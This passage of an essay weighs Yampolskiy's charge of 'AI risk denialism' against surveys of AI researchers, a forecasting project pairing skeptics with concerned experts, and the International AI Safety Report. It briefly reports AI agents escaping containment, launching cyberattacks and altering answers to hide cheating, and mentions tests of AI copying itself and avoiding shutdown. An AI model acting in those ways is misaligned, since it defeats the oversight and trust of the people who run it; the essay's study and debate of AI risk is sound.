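Reading can have a similar effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), texts that dealt explicitly with risk changed participants' views within a single session, while describing AI in human terms made a negligible difference. The content of a text therefore seems to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, although Yampolskiy had suggested that the choice of language influences how people perceive AI risk.

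Experts' opinions were harder to change. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four passages. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Russell, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of the passages had a statistically significant effect on opinions. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect.

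The readers' comments suggest why some were not persuaded. One objected that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph/set of datapoints" and that past trends do not predict the future. This reader had understood the argument and disputed one of its premises. The readers judged Russell's passage the most plausible, which fits the advice to cite credible people and avoid vivid disasters, but the differences between passages were not significant either.

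### Eighty hours of argument

A few minutes of reading is hardly a fair test of what an intelligent person would conclude from the best work on AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a much better test, which they report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, they had 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI spend eight weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement.

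Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, and two were experts in relevant fields. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Some readers of the tournament's results suspected, much as Yampolskiy would, that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk.

This time the organizers made sure they had the chance. The skeptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and other material recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. They questioned AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours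 on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse of the population or the world economy lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, although three of the six attributed the change to the political and public response to AI risk. The concerned group's final median was still more than 160 times the skeptics'.

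Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that there is moderate evidence that ignorance or misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement. This is a problem for Yampolskiy, because the skeptics were sharp people who studied material that advocates had picked for them and remained unconvinced that a catastrophe was at all likely.

In Yampolskiy's defense, the organizers chose skeptics who had already given low forecasts and defended them well, so the group probably included few people who are easily persuaded. Also, his claim, read literally, is only that a sharp mind will see the scientific merits of the literature. Many of the skeptics did find the risk worrying, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If he means only this, he may well be right, but then education will not resolve most of the disagreement.

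### What they disagree about

The skeptics in the project also expected powerful AI. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The two groups differed over what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

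The two groups based their forecasts on different starting points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from the history of species: many large mammals died out when humans arrived on most continents, so the arrival of something much more intelligent than us looked to them like very bad news. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted to see demonstrations.

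One such demonstration would be if independent evaluators found that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. This was among the best tests the participants could find that would be settled by 2030, yet Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The groups' estimates were closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, with a median of 30% among the skeptics and 40% in the concerned group.

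The slow pace of most change and the fate of large mammals are both reasonable but loose precedents, and further reading seems unlikely to settle which is the better guide. A skeptic who prefers the first is making their own judgment about the evidence, even if the literature can inform it.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern in public debate. They used language models to break statements about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. In the September 2026 revision, 40.1% of the basic disagreements over existential risk were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values.

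Their material includes separate episodes with LeCun and Yampolskiy. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep pace. He thinks everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and says humanity would get no second chance after a failure. They disagree about how fast the technology will develop and whether its failures will be recoverable, and LeCun can argue his side without a straw man.

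### Which causes have support?

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about anyone's motives, and a podcast guest with a financial interest could offer the same forecasts as one without. Field's figures are slight evidence about motives. People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated (an average rating of 3.57 against 3.27), as a conflict of interest would predict. But they were less inclined to say that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), when a conflict of interest would predict the opposite. Fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so neither difference proves much.

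Of the six causes, expertise in the wrong field and unfamiliarity with the literature have the best support. Many AI researchers do not know the basic ideas of AI safety, and newcomers can become more worried when they hear the case for AI risk. How much of the existing doubt this explains is uncertain, and the 5% of the variation explained so far is small. Weak versions of the argument may well mislead some people, though not the forecasters who spent 80 hours on strong ones. Professional skepticism is largely untested as a cause. The superforecasters' distrust of long theoretical arguments resembles Shermer's, but it is a view about evidence, and a view is not wrong just because someone's job rewards it.

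Yampolskiy's list doesn't include people who have studied the case for AI risk, can state it fairly, have no obvious stake in the matter and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. At least some of the skeptics in the 2023 project seem to have been like this.

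## Is doubt about AI risk a kind of denialism?

Someone who has studied the case for AI risk and still thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely may be mistaken, but calling them a denier is a more serious charge. Denialism is the rejection of a well-supported scientific finding for reasons other than the evidence, so the charge requires both a well-supported finding and some sign that the person has other reasons for doubting it.

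Yampolskiy adapts his definition of AI risk denial from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. It covers any dismissal of the danger, or "unwarranted doubt" about it, that goes against the scientific consensus. He adds that many deniers call themselves skeptics. He also thinks denial can be implicit, when someone accepts the findings but does not face up to them or change what they do.

Yampolskiy draws an analogy with climate change, where he says denial dangerously delayed government action. Denial of AI risk could likewise leave safety research underfunded and AI systems without safeguards. He concludes that people should call out this denial, as they do in history, healthcare and biology. AI may leave even less room for error than climate change. He compares global warming to a "soft takeoff", in which AI improves gradually, and says a "hard takeoff" to superintelligence would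 be like the planet warming by 100 degrees in a week.

That image shows how little time a hard takeoff would leave, but not how likely one is. Climate scientists can estimate warming from physics and more than a century of temperature records, but Yampolskiy himself says nobody knows how fast AI will take off.

The idea of implicit denial makes the word "denial" too broad. A researcher may accept that AI is dangerous and still work on malaria, because malaria seems more urgent or because they doubt they could help with AI. That may be a poor choice, but it isn't denial. By the same standard, anyone who accepts climate science but takes a holiday flight would be a climate denier.

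Yampolskiy calls denial of the risk from existing systems "pure denialism", but he accepts that doubt about future superintelligence can reasonably be called skepticism, because the evidence is weaker. This concession is fair, and it covers most of the objections on his list.

Yampolskiy doesn't keep to his distinction between skeptics and deniers. Right after introducing the deniers, he gives the 2009 AAAI panel as an example, although the panel's doubts were about a future intelligence explosion and a future large-scale loss of control. He may have meant the panel as an example of skeptics in general, but he later suggests rewriting its recommendations as a way to reduce "AI risk denialism".

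### What malicious AI proves

Yampolskiy says his strongest argument against deniers is malevolent AI, a case of deliberate harm he had already raised in 2015. He thinks nothing could be done about a person who sets out to build a dangerous system, and he says this makes the denialist's position "scientifically unsound".

The argument succeeds against anyone who sees no risk in any AI, and the evidence for it has improved since 2021. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented. It also reports more evidence of criminals and groups linked to governments using AI in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop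 biological weapons.

This argument shows that some risk exists. For malicious AI to cause human extinction, an attacker would need a sufficiently powerful system, and everyone else's defenses, including their own AI, would have to fail. A skeptic can accept the argument and still dispute how likely that is. The claim that nothing could be done is also too strong. Governments cannot stop every would-be bomb maker, but they restrict explosives and catch many of the people who try.

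Many AI researchers seem to combine worry about misuse with doubt about superintelligence. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of them to name their single biggest worry about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%. One respondent wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and instead feared what people would do with much less intelligent AI. In Yampolskiy's terms, this person is a skeptic and clearly not a denier.

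### Is there a consensus to deny?

Yampolskiy says there is a "broad consensus", in the AI safety community and beyond, that it is important to devote resources to making AI safe. He points to open letters with thousands of signatures, industry coalitions and new research centers at top universities. These are good evidence that many people want more safety research. But his definition of denial requires a consensus on the risk itself, and a researcher might sign a letter asking for research because they don't know how large the risk is.

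Other passages in his paper are evidence against a consensus. He quotes Baum's advice to "redouble efforts to build scientific consensus on superintelligence", but there would be little need to do this if a consensus already existed. In his conclusion, he writes that AI safety began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were skeptical.

Two large surveys allow a better test. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and they report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024.

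| Opinion | Share of researchers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research a higher priority | 70% | Grace and colleagues |
| The chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, is at least 5% | 58% | Grace and colleagues |
| The chance of such an outcome is at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on the question | Grace and colleagues |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
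| Existential risk is my greatest worry about AI | 3.4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Nothing about AI worries me | 1.4% | O’Donovan and colleagues |

Researchers are close to a consensus that AI gives some cause for worry, and a solid majority want more safety research, but they do not agree that a catastrophe is likely. Their median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%. If that median counted as the scientific finding, both LeCun's estimate of effectively zero and Yampolskiy's 99% would contradict it.

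Deniers in Yampolskiy's sense seem to be very rare in the field. Of the 3,718 researchers who answered the question about their greatest worry, only about 50 wrote that they had none.

It can both be true that 3.4% named existential risk and that 58% saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues asked for a single worry, and a person who sees a small chance of extinction may worry more about fraud that is already happening. They conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Their question doesn't fully support that conclusion, especially as 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable.

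They also criticize the earlier survey. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future, and that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that 15% of the people invited took part, compared with 4% in O'Donovan's survey. (O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.) Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group.

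This makes it unlikely that worried researchers skewed the result, but it also shows how little study the number reflects. People defer to a scientific consensus because experts have examined the evidence, and here researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. The wording of a question could also change the answers greatly. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the equivalent date for every occupation at 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same. Both surveys are also more than two years old, and opinions may have changed as the technology has.

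The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing AI has to the reports of the UN's climate panel. In it, Bengio and colleagues caution that experts disagree widely about how likely we are to lose control of AI, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) still begins its argument by claiming a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is that 38% of the researchers in Grace's survey saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which is a large and worrying minority but not a consensus.

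The commenter who objected to Yampolskiy's Pascal's Wager argument also accused him of appealing to authority only when it suits him. Yampolskiy cites a scientific consensus against the deniers, but when skeptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that 2 + 2 = 5 would be wrong even if every mathematician believed it.

Yampolskiy's best reply would be that the agreement of some experts counts more than that of others. We judge climate deniers by what climate scientists think, not by what all physicists think. Similarly, agreement among AI safety researchers could carry more weight than the opinions of other AI researchers. But as the commenter also noted, people often go into AI safety because they are already worried, so some of the agreement among them comes from who joins the field.

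Yampolskiy's other reply was that the skeptics had misreported what researchers think. The later survey supports him on this, since it found that most AI researchers do not regard the danger as negligible. He therefore did not need the example of the mathematicians.

### Climate, tobacco and AI

Medical researchers could count lung cancers among smokers, and climate scientists can demonstrate the greenhouse effect in a laboratory. Researchers can similarly observe the harm that AI does now, but not superintelligence. Baum pointed out in 2018 that forecasts about superintelligence depend on ideas about intelligence, which are far less settled than the physics of heat. He thought experts were less likely to agree about superintelligence than about climate change.

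There is more to observe now than there was then. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, the deep learning pioneer who chairs the international report described AI agents that had escaped their containment, launched cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. Incidents like these make the subject harder to dismiss, but we cannot tell from them how probable extinction is.

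Experts also disagree far more about AI than about the climate. Nearly all climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, whereas estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from almost zero to near certainty.

The motives are harder to compare. Yampolskiy recalls that tobacco companies assured the public that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies rejected concerns about fossil fuels "despite knowing better". AI companies have the same financial reason to resist regulation, yet several of their leaders talk publicly about catastrophe in a way that is hard to imagine from a tobacco executive of the 1950s. *An International Agreement* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who saw a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically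 wrong" for civilization.

Bengio complains that the AI companies admit the danger, offer no convincing technical solution and say they are locked in a race. That behavior fits Yampolskiy's idea of implicit denial better than most skeptics' views do. But a company may sincerely believe that its rivals would be more reckless if it stopped, in which case it would be making a questionable bet rather than denying the risk.

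The comparison with climate change helps Yampolskiy most on the danger of delay. Each year of delay makes climate change somewhat worse, but a superintelligence that nobody can control might leave no chance to correct the mistake. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and add that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work.

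This is a good reason to take precautions before the evidence is complete, but it is hard to reconcile with the charge of denialism. A denier is someone who rejects complete evidence, and people who urge action under uncertainty are conceding that the evidence is still incomplete.

### Politicized skepticism

Yampolskiy also borrows from Baum a distinction that suits the subject better, between intellectual skepticism, which aims at understanding, and politicized skepticism, which is public doubt that serves some other aim. Baum's main model of politicized skepticism is the tobacco industry's strategy, adopted in the 1950s, of promoting the idea that the science on cancer was unresolved and that governments therefore should not regulate cigarettes. Calling skepticism politicized requires evidence about its purpose but no scientific consensus, and the doubt may still turn out to be correct.

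In 2018 Baum found little politicized skepticism about superintelligence. The skeptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly argued in a constructive tone, and only two of 45 projects to develop AGI dismissed concerns about its risks. He did see hints of politicized skepticism among academics who wanted to protect their field's reputation and technology executives who had reason to fear regulation. He also thought it could become especially potent in AI because many of the experts best placed to judge the danger are building the technology, whereas the agronomists who grow tobacco were not the ones studying cancer.

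Politicians have since taken up the subject. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and in July the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race".

In his remark, Vance plays down worry about safety for the sake of an economic and strategic aim, which is close to the pattern Baum was watching for. The remark is weaker evidence of what he believes, since a politician can sincerely doubt a danger and also dislike regulation. It is not evidence about whether LeCun is right.

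Baum suggested that AI companies might also voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment. Warnings from AI executives therefore deserve as much scrutiny as their reassurances.

### The case for and against the word

One objection to the word "denialism" is that it draws attention to motives, and both sides have them. Yampolskiy has a professional interest in AI safety. He also declares a conflict of interest as a human being who does not want to be exterminated, an interest that skeptics presumably share. AI Impacts says it had little incentive to please its funders because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. A skeptic could take that as a sign that there is money in being concerned about AI risk. These interests don't show that either side's arguments are wrong.

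Each side also suspects the other of ignorance. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

The label also covers people who have little in common. It could apply both to the superforecasters who spent 80 hours on the question and put the risk at about 0.1%, and to someone who has read nothing and finds the subject silly. It is also insulting, because it brings to mind Holocaust denial, the best-known denialism in the field of history, which is the first field Yampolskiy mentions. Yet he complains at length about the names that skeptics call people like him, among them "luddite", "paranoid" and "fearmongers". He also hopes to educate the skeptics, but few people learn much from someone who starts by calling them deniers.

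However, "denial" is accurate when the critic shows which established fact the speaker has rejected. Some dismissal of AI risk is uninformed, and it can do harm when it comes from people who decide on budgets and laws. A person who claims that AI harms nobody today contradicts a public record, much like a person who claims that the planet has not warmed. Calling that "skepticism" would make it sound more reasonable than it is. Doubt about the probability of extinction does not reject an established fact, so it is not denial in this sense.

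The word "denialism" has also become ambiguous, because some people now use "AI denialism" to mean refusing to believe that AI is as capable as it is. Someone who is a denialist in this sense may still be very worried about AI, for example because companies are relying on software that doesn't work. An enthusiast who expects superintelligence within a few years may also dismiss every warning about it.

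### The 2023 definition

In their sequel, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy drop the reference to consensus from the definition of denialism. They define it as disregarding the dangers of AI and dismissing the idea that they exist. Skeptics, by contrast, accept that AI could do harm but doubt how much, and they favor further research.

This is an improvement in one respect, because nobody has to count experts to apply it. Many people who could have counted as denialists under the 2021 wording also no longer do. For example, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and supports more research is plainly a skeptic.

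But the new definition also has problems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also describe denialists as people who think the benefits of AI far outweigh the risks, but weighing risks requires admitting that they exist. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% of researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, and nearly all of those asked for a concern had one. Without a consensus or another standard of evidence, the definition also fails to distinguish denial from an honest mistake.

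Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call the distinction between skeptics and denialists "essential" but make little use of it. They answer both groups together, without saying which group each person they quote belongs to.
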